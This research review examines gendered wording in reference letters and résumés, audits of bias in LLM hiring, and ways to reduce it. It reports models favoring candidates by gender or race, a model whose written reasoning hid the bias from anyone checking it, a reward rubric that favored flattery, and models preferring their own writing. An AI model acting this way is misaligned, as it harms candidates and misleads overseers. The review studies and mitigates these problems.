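In *Feminized Management and Backlash Toward Agentic Women* (1999), Laurie Rudman and Peter Glick had people judge agentic and communal applicants for a management job. One description of the job stressed traditionally masculine demands, and the other also asked for social skills. People thought the agentic women were less socially skilled than the agentic men, but this lowered the women's hiring ratings only for the job that asked for social skills. Communal applicants of either sex got low ratings for both jobs,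 so seeming communal instead would not have helped the women.

Rudman and Glick found the same penalty in *Prescriptive Gender Stereotypes and Backlash Toward Agentic Women* (2001), but female applicants who were both agentic and communal faced no discrimination. This suggests that readers object less to a woman's agency than to an apparent lack of warmth.

*Penalties for Success* (Heilman, Wallen and colleagues, 2004) reports three experiments on reactions to successful women. People liked successful women less than equally successful men, but only in typically male jobs. Being disliked led to worse overall evaluations and weaker recommendations for rewards.

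These results seem to disagree about which jobs are risky for an agentic woman because they measure different things. Rudman and Glick found a hiring penalty when the job gave people a reason to care about niceness. Heilman and colleagues measured how much people liked someone who already had the job. An employer looking for a tough manager might hire a woman despite not warming to her, but that lack of warmth might lower her later evaluations.

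*The Subtle Suspension of Backlash* (Williams and Tiedens, 2016), a meta-analysis of research on dominant behavior, found that dominance reduced women's likability relative to men's by about 0.2 standard deviations. The penalty was about 0.6 for outcomes such as hiring, though fewer studies measured these. People judged dominant women and men equally competent. Direct demands made women less likable, but subtler signals such as eye contact did not.

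A recommender calling a woman "decisive" is a milder signal than watching her make demands, and the praise comes from someone else. The penalty for agentic wording in letters could therefore be smaller than these averages. However, *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites a study in which women whose cover letters used less feminine language were less likely to be hired for male-dominated jobs. This is consistent with backlash, although women who write differently may also differ in other ways. By contrast, the psychology professors in Madera and colleagues' study gave lower ratings to communal letters for both women and men.

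If readers respond differently to the same words depending on the candidate's gender, closing the wording gap can widen the gap in outcomes. Suppose a communal letter gets any candidate an interview 20% of the time, while an agentic letter raises this to 26% for a man but only 22% for a woman. If 60% of men's letters and 50% of women's letters are agentic, men get interviews 23.6% of the time and women 21%, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. If every letter becomes agentic, the gap grows to 4 points.

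If a reward model pushes the policy to make every letter agentic, the wording gap disappears, but the interview gap grows from 2.6 to 4 percentage points. Women get more interviews only if employers offer more overall. If the number of interviews is fixed and half the candidates are women, their share falls from 47.1% to 45.8%. If agentic wording lowers a woman's chances, women get fewer interviews even when the total can grow.

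### Salary estimates for matched résumés

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of machine readers, reported in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés from 24 occupational categories, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in the name and honorific, the pronouns, a few descriptive phrases, and a clause about affiliations and languages. That clause was the same for women and men in the same racial or ethnic group, so it cannot explain a gender difference.

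The descriptive phrases followed gender stereotypes. A woman's version might describe her as "empathetic" and a "people manager" whom colleagues found "caring, supportive, pleasant, and empathetic". A man's version might describe him as "decisive" and a "senior manager" whom colleagues found "confident, ambitious, and result-oriented".

Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) read every version in two roles. One was a regular recruiter working under time pressure without training in avoiding bias. The other was a senior human resources expert with fairness training who uses standardized methods. In each role, the model estimated the candidate's salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation. The full design called for 1,490,400 requests.

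When instructed to consider the entire profile, all five models gave the male versions a higher average salary in both roles. The advantage ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average, or $756 to $2,715 a year. It appeared in all six racial and ethnic groups and under 48 ways of analyzing the data. The results for the six groups are not independent confirmations because the profiles all used the same gendered phrases.

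The result for an individual résumé was much less predictable. The male version's average advantage was only 0.12 to 0.37 standard deviations of the differences between each candidate's two versions, so many candidates got an equal or higher estimate as a woman. Differences between racial groups varied more from model to model than the gender difference did.

The senior role did not reliably reduce the gap. Under the entire-profile instruction, it significantly changed the gap only for GPT-3.5, narrowing it by $321. It had a larger effect on the overall level of the estimates, moving it by 3.6% to 9.4% in four of the five models.

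The suggested jobs differed less. The first suggested job was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for male versions, and some of the men's phrases already named a senior management position. The lists for the male and female versions shared few exact titles, but that alone is not evidence of bias, because in a small check with GPT-4o-mini, two answers to an identical request overlapped about as little.

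### The name and the wording

In the main study, each male name came with male-coded phrases and each female name with female-coded ones. To separate the effects of name and wording, Keita and colleagues drew 300 résumés at random and added two versions, one with a woman's name and male-coded wording and one with a man's name and female-coded wording. They used only White and Black versions, and four models because GPT-3.5 was no longer available. The table shows how much the average salary estimate rose when they switched the name or the wording from female to male.

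| Increase in estimated salary (%) | Male name, honorific and pronouns | Male-coded wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, regular recruiter | −0.41 (not significant) | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek, regular recruiter | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Llama, regular recruiter | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Mistral, regular recruiter | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | −0.19 (not significant) | 1.49 | 1.29 |
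| DeepSeek, senior expert | 0.45 (not significant) | 1.51 | 1.96 |
| Llama, senior expert | 1.99 | 1.68 | 3.67 |
| Mistral, senior expert | 0.47 (not significant) | 2.85 | 3.32 |

Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight cases. The male name, honorific and pronouns significantly raised it in four, where they accounted for 32% to 59% of the total gap. Those four cases alone overstate the importance of the name, honorific and pronouns. Across all eight, they added about 0.8% on average and the wording added about 1.8%, so their share was about 30%. In six of the eight cases, a woman with male-coded wording got a higher average estimate than a man with female-coded wording.

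However, agentic language is only part of the wording effect. The male-coded phrases included "board committee chair" and "senior manager", while the female-coded ones included "team lead" and "people manager". A reader could reasonably expect a board committee chair to earn more than a team lead, regardless of character. When both versions in the main study said "business leader", the male advantage remained in all ten combinations of model and role, though it was statistically clear in only six. The versions still differed in both the name and the other descriptive words, so this comparison doesn't show how much the agentic adjectives alone add to salary.

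Keita and colleagues also tested whether male-coded wording raised the estimate by a different amount for men than for women. The difference was significant in only one of the eight cases, Mistral acting as a regular recruiter. The experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it gives little sign that these models penalize women for agentic wording as some human readers do. If a model does not, giving women and men the same wording would remove the larger part of the salary gap and leave the part due to the name.

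In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, agentic wording seemed to disadvantage women more than men, but that wording described the job, not the candidate.

### What the models wrote about the candidates

The recommendations also looked stereotyped, but the models were often repeating words from the résumés. Adjectives about warmth made up a larger share of all adjectives for women than for men, by 0.84 to 2.28 percentage points, and adjectives about agency made up a smaller share, by 0.33 to 2.09 points.

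Measuring this repetition by deleting "strong" only from men's recommendations would create a false difference. It was inserted only for men, but models also call candidates strong without prompting, and the word made up about two-thirds of all agency adjectives. Keita and colleagues therefore deleted from both recommendations every adjective that appeared in only one of the two résumé versions. In the regular recruiter role, this reduced the agency difference to between 0.01 and 0.53 points. The warmth difference almost disappeared for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral, but 70% of it remained for DeepSeek.

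The 300-résumé experiment supports the same explanation. Changing only the name, honorific and pronouns significantly affected warmth or agency in just one of 16 tests. In that test, GPT-4o-mini, as the senior expert, used a smaller share of agentic adjectives for men, contrary to the stereotype. Changing the descriptive phrases had much clearer effects in most models.

A model can still do harm by repeating gendered wording from its source material. If a referee calls a woman "caring" and a man "decisive", a model that summarizes their applications may pass those words on to a manager who never reads the originals. An audit that gave the model identical facts about both candidates would not detect this, because the difference comes from the material the model receives.

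### Audits in which models favor women

Most recent audits that change only the candidate's name find that models favor women. An, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100 (*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, 2024). Women scored about 0.45 points higher than men with similar qualifications.

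Even a difference that small can affect who passes a cutoff. At a threshold of 80, which about 35% of candidates met, white women passed 1.4 percentage points more often than comparable white men, Black women 1.7 points more often, and Black men 1.4 points less often. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), by the same researchers, reports that all five models in their later study gave women higher scores.

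The preference can be larger when a model has to choose between two people. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions and then swapped the male and female names. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 significantly favored women. When they scored one CV at a time, the gender difference was negligible. An employer who tests a model only on single applications could therefore miss a gender gap that appears when the model compares candidates.

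Context can have a similar effect. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias when a simple hiring request included an instruction not to discriminate. Adding details such as a company's name and a description of its culture produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, favoring women over men and Black candidates over white ones. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones.

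In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often for Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which the decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. The model's reasoning never mentioned either, so a person checking it would not have noticed the bias. In one example, the reasoning described government experience as transferable for a Black woman but counted the same experience against a white man.

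The gender that models favor varies between tests. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that GPT-3.5 said yes to men 1.92 percentage points more often than to women, although An and colleagues had found that it gave women higher scores. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ranked women higher, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked men higher. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the five models that scored women higher in the later study by An and colleagues. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job description.

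Older screening methods can also behave differently. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can match similar texts. The models significantly favored female names in only 11.1% of cases.

A reader can show no gender gap and still be useless for hiring if it gives every candidate nearly the same score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) audited eight AI platforms and found that several that appeared relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience.

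### How a model can favor women's names and men's wording

A model can favor female names and still give higher scores to applications with male-coded wording. Suppose it adds *n* points for a woman's name and *w* points for each agentic phrase that replaces a communal one. If men's applications contain *a*<sub>m</sub> agentic phrases on average and women's contain *a*<sub>w</sub>, men's average lead is

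$$w\,(a_m - a_w) - n$$

With *n* at 1 and *w* at 0.5, women lead by one point when the wording is the same. The groups tie if men's applications have two more agentic phrases than women's, and men lead by one point if theirs have four more. An audit that changes only names keeps the wording equal, so it measures *n* but not the effect of differences in wording.

GPT-4o-mini may favor both women's names and male-coded wording. In Rozado's test, it chose women significantly more often than men when the CVs were otherwise the same. In Keita and colleagues' experiment, its estimates were slightly but not significantly higher for women's names, while male-coded wording raised the estimates enough to put the male versions ahead.

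This cannot explain the whole disagreement, because some models predicted higher salaries for men even when the wording was identical. DeepSeek-V3 did so as a regular recruiter, although it favored women in Rozado's test. The reason may be that Keita and colleagues asked the models to "predict" a candidate's salary. A model that has learned that men tend to earn more could predict a higher salary for a man without rating him the better candidate. Keita and colleagues suggest that the different outputs may matter but did not test this. An employer who used such predictions to make salary offers would still perpetuate the pay gap.

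These results may overstate the effect of wording in ordinary letters, where the gap is smaller. Each of Keita and colleagues' male versions had four or five male-coded adjectives, which the female version replaced with a similar number of female-coded ones. The clearest gap in human-written letters was about one agentic word in a thousand, and the newest test of ChatGPT's letters found no significant gap in either agentic or communal words. If the effect on salary shrinks in proportion, a difference of one adjective would change salary by roughly 0.4%, and the differences in human-written and ChatGPT letters would usually change it by less. A consistent preference for women's or men's names could then matter more than the wording.

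### When one model writes and another reads

Applicants increasingly use language models to write résumés that other language models will read. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied this with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before such tools were common. They had models write a new opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its contents. Each model then compared its own summary with the human-written one and chose the stronger.

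The larger models strongly favored their own summaries, even after Xu and colleagues adjusted for measures of writing quality. They report a bias of 82% for GPT-4o, the difference between its chances of choosing its own summary and the human-written one. This means it chose its own about 91% of the time. The preference mostly remained when the models polished the human summary instead of writing a new one. Human judges preferred some of the human-written summaries that the models rejected.

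The evidence that models prefer their own particular style is weaker. After the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 percentage points, but GPT-4o favored DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. Comparisons that used human judgments of quality found no significant self-preference between models. Much of the effect may therefore be a preference for polished, model-like writing in general.

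In simulated hiring rounds, candidates whose summary came from the model doing the screening were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantages in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Each pool listed the same five candidates twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a model-written one, so the model was often choosing between two descriptions of one person. The writing would probably matter less with real applicants, who also differ in their qualifications.

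Xu and colleagues did not compare women with men or measure agentic and communal wording. They adjusted for "clout", the word-based score for confidence and authority, so the preference they found is probably not just for confident language. This preference would create a gender gap if women and men used writing tools at different rates, even if the tools described everyone in the same way. If women and men used the tools at the same rate, it would mainly hurt people of either gender who write their own applications.

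The writing model can also introduce differences. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined résumé summaries that models wrote for the same candidate under different names. For Google's Gemma, differences in how the summaries evaluated candidates were linked to disagreement in later hiring scores. Unusually large differences between names were less common for longer résumés in seven of the eight models, and for candidates who fit the job better in six. Model-written letters showed a similar pattern, in which a detailed biography left less room for stereotypes than a bare request. Candidates with short résumés and a less obvious match to the job may therefore be the most affected by the model's wording.

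## Ways to reduce the gap

Developers can change the reward model, the policy's training or the finished text, and employers can change how they read it. No single remedy is enough. An even-handed reward model doesn't change readers' prejudices, and if the policy already writes differently about women and men, applying the same preference to both doesn't change the odds ratio. Switching base models or collecting more preference data can change how strongly a reward model favors agentic words overall, but neither targets gender differences. Telling a model to be fair is also unreliable, since that instruction widened Mistral's gap in professor reviews.

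Researchers have tested most of the more targeted remedies on other kinds of bias, so the effect of these remedies on agentic and communal wording in letters is partly a guess.

### Retraining the reward model

If a reward model overvalues some feature, a developer can train it on examples in which answers with that feature lose. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They took preference pairs in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. The winning answer stayed the same, so the new pairs included, for example, jargon-filled answers that lost. The researchers then further trained four existing reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones.

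The researchers compared plain answers with versions that had the fault being tested, and counted how often the reward models disagreed with a majority of human judges. After the extra training, average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery less than people did, so the training overcorrected. Performance on RewardBench hardly changed, which suggests that the method does little harm to general quality.

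If a developer used this recipe for agentic wording, adding agentic phrases to losing letters would teach the reward model to give such phrases less reward in everyone's letters. That would lower the overall level of agentic language but wouldn't directly address *D*, the extra reward for agentic wording in letters about men. A better design would include every pair of letters twice, once about a woman and once about a man, with the same winner both times. The developer should also measure *D* beforehand, because training only on pairs in which agentic women win could give an unbiased reward model a gender preference.

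Rewriting can introduce accidental differences between two versions of a letter. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model add a fault to an answer and then remove it, and compared the two rewritten versions. Because both had been rewritten, the side effects of rewriting were more likely to cancel out. The same technique would suit an experiment comparing agentic and communal letters, which nobody appears to have run.

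Developers can also train the reward model under a fairness constraint. Demir and colleagues cite one such method, *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), which comes with a limit on how much less fair the trained policy can become. It can impose demographic parity (usually defined as similar results for each group), equalized odds (similar error rates for each group) or counterfactual fairness (the same result for a person if only their group changed).

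The choice of constraint strongly affects wording. In the earlier invented example, a man's agentic and communal letters scored 3.4 and 3.1, and a woman's scored 3.0 and 2.9. Adding 0.3 points to both of her scores would make the averages equal, but *D* would still be 0.2, and training would still favor agentic wording more strongly for the man than for the woman. Requiring each letter to score the same for both would reduce *D* to zero.

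### Replacing one score with a rubric

A rubric makes the reward easier to inspect. Gaebler and colleagues used a language model to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public document about how the model should behave, into 329 separate criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. They used the 89 that were most relevant to their experiments. A language model scores an answer on every criterion, and the reward is

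$$r(x,y) = \sum_i \beta_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where φ is the answer's score on criterion *i* and β is that criterion's weight. The researchers estimated the weights from a model's rankings of answers, but a developer can read them and change any that look wrong. For Gemma 3, the estimated weight on flattery turned out to be positive, although the constitution discourages flattery. Penalizing it made the trained model's ratings depend much less on the user's opinion, though some dependence remained.

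The rubric's discrimination criterion makes stereotypes hard to learn. The grader removes the demographic details from a request, gets a new answer from the model, and scores how much the original answer differs from it. The score does not depend on the direction of the difference, so this criterion can penalize treating a woman differently but cannot favor recommending that she become a nurse.

To test this protection, Gaebler and colleagues corrupted preference data about job recommendations. Each request described a person with a female or male name and offered two occupations, one at least 90% female and the other at most 10% female. When a preference went against the stereotype, they reversed it with probability *q*, which they raised from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. If half the preferences followed the stereotype at the start, a *q* of 0.4 would raise that share to about 70%.

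The researchers then trained five ordinary neural reward models and refitted the rubric's weights at each dose. They used each reward model to choose the better of two answers to each of 2,000 requests, then trained policies to imitate the chosen answers. With the neural reward models, the policies' recommendations became more stereotyped as the dose rose. The bias also spread to movie recommendations, which were not in the corrupted data. With the rubric, recommendations changed little at any dose. The results were similar for all three base models.

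The comparison somewhat favors the rubric, however. The neural reward models received 400 hiring preferences, all subject to corruption. The rubric's weights came from 200 of those preferences and about 600 uncorrupted rankings on other subjects, which probably helped keep the weights stable. The policies also learned by imitating chosen answers, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a policy used reinforcement learning to search for high-scoring answers.

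A rubric for letters might reward "gives evidence of leadership" by the same amount for everyone. The preference would be uniform if the language model doing the grading recognized leadership equally well in women and men. Grading takes a lot of computation, since Gaebler and colleagues needed about 2.35 million scores for Gemma alone.

### Changing how the policy learns

GRPO never compares a woman's answers with a man's, so Demir and colleagues used the paired requests described earlier to try four ways of adding that comparison.

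| Method | What training encourages | Typical remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Response Matching | The same probability for each next token under both requests | Answers start alike and then drift apart |
| Reward Symmetrization | A high average score under both requests | Whole paragraphs of unprompted remarks about the group |
| Reward Expectation Matching | Equal average rewards for the two sets of answers | Different framing and advice for each group |
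| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | Equal average rewards when both sets answer the same request | Mostly unprompted remarks and disclaimers |

Response Matching penalizes harmless differences such as "she" and "he". Reward Symmetrization is too lenient, because an answer that scores 10 under one request and 2 under the other averages 6 and beats an answer that scores 5 under both. Reward Expectation Matching compares scores across two requests, but reward models don't learn a common scale for different requests. If the reward model adds 0.2 points to every answer under the male request, this method could treat the offset as a real difference between the answers and train the policy to write worse answers for men.

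Transformed Reward Expectation Matching avoids the problem of scale by scoring both sets of answers under the same request. Let *w* be a request about a woman and *m* the same request about a man, with answers *y*<sub>w</sub> and *y*<sub>m</sub>. A simple program, τ, swaps the gendered words in an answer. Training then tries to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(w,y_w)]-\mathbb{E}[r(w,\tau(y_m))]\big)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(m,y_m)]-\mathbb{E}[r(m,\tau(y_w))]\big)^2$$

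while still pursuing the ordinary reward.

Suppose the requests ask for a colleague's strengths as a ward manager. The policy tends to write "She looks after her staff" for the woman and "He makes difficult decisions quickly" for the man. The program changes his answer to "She makes difficult decisions quickly", and the reward model scores it under the woman's request. The program also rewrites her answers for the man's request. If, under the woman's request, the answers written for her average 3.0 and those rewritten from his average 2.8, the gap is 0.2. If, under the man's request, the answers written for him average 3.3 and those rewritten from hers average 2.9, the gap is 0.4. The loss is the average of the squared gaps, 0.04 and 0.16, which is 0.10. Adding a constant to every score under the man's request would change neither gap.

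Training uses these gaps to adjust each answer's reward slightly. In this example, an answer about the woman loses some reward for scoring well under her own request, but gains twice as much for scoring equally well after the program rewrites it for the man. This rewards the policy for describing her in ways that would also earn a high score for him.

This method can reduce gender differences in the policy's wording that an even-handed reward model alone cannot. If the reward favors agentic wording equally for both genders but the policy uses more of it for men, the men's rewritten answers will outscore the women's own, and the correction will pull the two sets together. But the correction acts only on differences that affect the score. If the reward model scored agentic and communal answers equally, the policy could describe every man as decisive and every woman as caring, and both gaps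 would still be zero.

In the experiment, three language models rated the open-ended answers from this fourth method as the most even-handed. All four methods kept most of the gain in helpfulness, and all slowed the growth of bias, but none stopped it. With Reward Expectation Matching, for example, yes-or-no decisions still depended on the group far more at the end than at the start. The starting policy is a strict baseline for bias because it was even-handed, though not very helpful.

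The formula may partly explain why some bias remains. As the two sets of answers become more alike, the correction shrinks toward zero, while the ordinary reward still favors answers tailored to each group. Training should therefore reduce the gap without eliminating it. After training with the fourth method, each group's own answers still scored between 0.41 and 0.97 points higher than the other group's rewritten ones.

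When Demir and colleagues doubled the correction's weight, group differences in yes-or-no decisions shrank further, but average reward fell and the open-ended answers became less even-handed. In other runs, they mixed in requests where gender or race legitimately matters. Differences in yes-or-no decisions then grew as much with the fourth method as with ordinary GRPO, and the policy answered fewer questions correctly when the correct answer required treating groups differently.

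The method would also need changes to work for reference letters. The program swaps pronouns and titles but not names, so a letter about Hannah would call her "he". It also swaps pronouns and titles that refer to other people in the text. A language model could rewrite letters more carefully, but it would have to process every answer during training and might introduce differences of its own. Even with the simple program, each run for a model with 4 billion parameters took about 30 hours on three large graphics processors.

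Another approach is to intervene while the model is writing. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) describes switching off neurons associated with gender. The study measured the effect on pronouns and gendered nouns, but not on whether the model describes women with agentic words such as "decisive".

### Removing gender from letters and applications

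An employer could delete clues to each candidate's gender from the recommendation letters it receives. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) tried this on 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anesthesiology residency. They removed the names, replaced male words such as "he" and "father" with female ones, and trained classifiers to guess each applicant's gender from the edited text.

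The best classifier was right 63.3% of the time. Guessing "male" every time would have been right more often, because men made up 69% of the sample. The classifier identified about 40% of the women and 74% of the men. Giving women and men equal weight, its average was 57%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the letters still contained weak clues to gender.

Alexander and colleagues then masked the nouns, verbs and adjectives most closely linked to each gender. The same classifier's average fell only to 56% or 57%, depending on how they chose the words. Llama 2's scores fell much further, but to what a model would get by labeling nearly every letter "male", which could mean either that masking removed the clues or just that the model's training had failed.

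Many of the words that revealed gender had little to do with agency or communion. "Humanitarian", "delightful" and "children" were associated with women, while "military", "combat" and "humble" were associated with men. Deleting "combat" might hide a candidate's gender, but also part of their career. Masked letters can also be ungrammatical, so Alexander and colleagues consider them more suitable for machines than for human readers.

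Deleting gendered words can also make a biased system look fair. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. They had a language model remove signs of gender from the documents and then converted the text to embeddings, the lists of numbers that many screening systems use. Given one application from a woman and one from a man, a simple model could still tell which was which 81.3% of the time, compared with 99.6% before the deletions. A system trained on biased decisions could use the remaining clues against women. An audit that swapped names and pronouns would miss this bias, because the system deletes the words that the audit changes.

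Isley and colleagues recommend scoring applications on a rubric. They worked with the program's admissions staff to define 396 measures, covering coursework, work experience and what the letters report. Language models then scored every application. Given one application from a woman and one from a man, a model using these scores could correctly identify the woman's application only 61.7% of the time.

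To see how each approach handles biased training data, the researchers raised men's admissions scores by an average of *b* points and lowered women's by the same amount, on a scale from 4 to 20. They then trained models to predict the altered scores. For the model that used ordinary embeddings, the average advantage of presenting an application as a man's was roughly

$$-0.64 + 2b \times 0.91$$

The −0.64 is a slight advantage the model gave women even without added bias. The 0.91 is the increase in how likely an application seemed to be a man's when its names, pronouns and similar clues changed from female to male. With *b* at 1, the same person would gain about 1.2 points by appearing male. With *b* at 2.5, almost no women were in the top fifth. The rubric-based model showed almost no such bias at any level, and its top fifth had the best balance of women and men and the highest original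 scores.

This test favors the rubric, because the program's staff both helped define its criteria and produced the scores that counted as correct. The approach also takes staff time, since the researchers had to study the guidelines, observe evaluations and take part in committee discussions. And a rubric can only score what a letter contains, so it cannot make up for a referee who never mentions a woman's research.

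### Editing by the letter writer

The easiest remedy is for the person who signs a letter to edit it. In the editorial *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?*, Leung, Sagar and colleagues (2023) suggest giving a language model the candidate's CV and having it draft parts of the letter, or writing a rough draft and having the model polish it. The signer remains responsible for every word. They did not test either approach, but the first has some indirect support, since models' letters showed a smaller gap when the request included a detailed biography.

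Websites that flag gendered words can help a writer notice a pattern, but they have the same weaknesses as other word lists and cannot check whether a description is accurate. A writer could instead ask the model for the same letter with the pronouns switched and compare the two. Differences in a single pair may be random, but they can show the writer which achievements or qualities to check. An editor can also catch doubt raisers and missing details about the candidate's work.

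### Choosing a target

Suppose Maria, a nurse, applies to manage a hospital ward. Her record supports six strong sentences in a recommendation letter: four about caring for patients and training junior nurses, and two about decisions she made. Letters for men who apply for the same job average three of each kind.

If the target is equal wording, Maria's letter should also have three agentic and three communal sentences. Her referee would have to leave out something she did well or redescribe it, so that "trained six new nurses" becomes "led a team of six". If the target is wording faithful to her record, she keeps her four communal sentences and two agentic ones. A man with the same record would get the same letter, so a counterfactual pair would show no gap. But comparing all the women's letters with all the men's might still reveal one.

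Equal outcomes may require a different remedy. In the invented example from the previous section, a communal letter gave any candidate a 20% chance of an interview, while an agentic letter gave a man 26% and a woman 22%. Neither letter can raise Maria's chance to 26%. She and a man with the same record can have the same letter and the same chance only if both use the communal one, which leaves each with 20%. The unequal response comes from the employer, so the better remedy is to change how the employer evaluates letters.

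Forcing groups to match can also harm the people it is supposed to help. Isley and colleagues tested a method that averages the predictions for a female and a male version of each application. The original model slightly favored the female versions, so the averaging lowered women's scores. The admissions officers' scores showed no significant gender difference once the researchers accounted for the rubric's criteria. The model's apparent favoritism probably made up for relevant information that its embeddings had missed. Selecting applicants by the averaged scores produced a class with fewer women and weaker academic preparation than selecting them by the rubric.

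The most defensible goal for a model that writes reference letters is to describe each person accurately, because a reference is meant to be evidence about a particular person. Developers can test for this with counterfactual pairs, which are prompts that differ only in the person's gender. However, models tend to repeat gendered adjectives from their source material, so a referee should give the model notes about what each person did.

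Even when letters are faithful, an employer still has to decide how much to value each quality. Isley and colleagues distinguish disparate treatment, in which someone fares differently because of their group, from disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage. An employer could treat Maria the same as a man with her record and still undervalue the work of training junior nurses, which would hurt women if they do more of it.

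Deleting communal words from women's letters would make that problem worse in jobs that depend on communal qualities. Leung and colleagues argue that letter writers should not aim to call women "caring" or "nurturing" less often, since every physician ideally has these qualities. Some evidence on how readers respond supports them. Communal words were associated with higher ratings for medical teachers, though with lower ones for applicants to a psychology department. In Rudman and Glick's experiment, agentic women who also seemed communal escaped backlash. A referee for a ward manager's job who notices that only women's letters mention kindness should look for evidence of it in the men's records before cutting it from Maria's letter.
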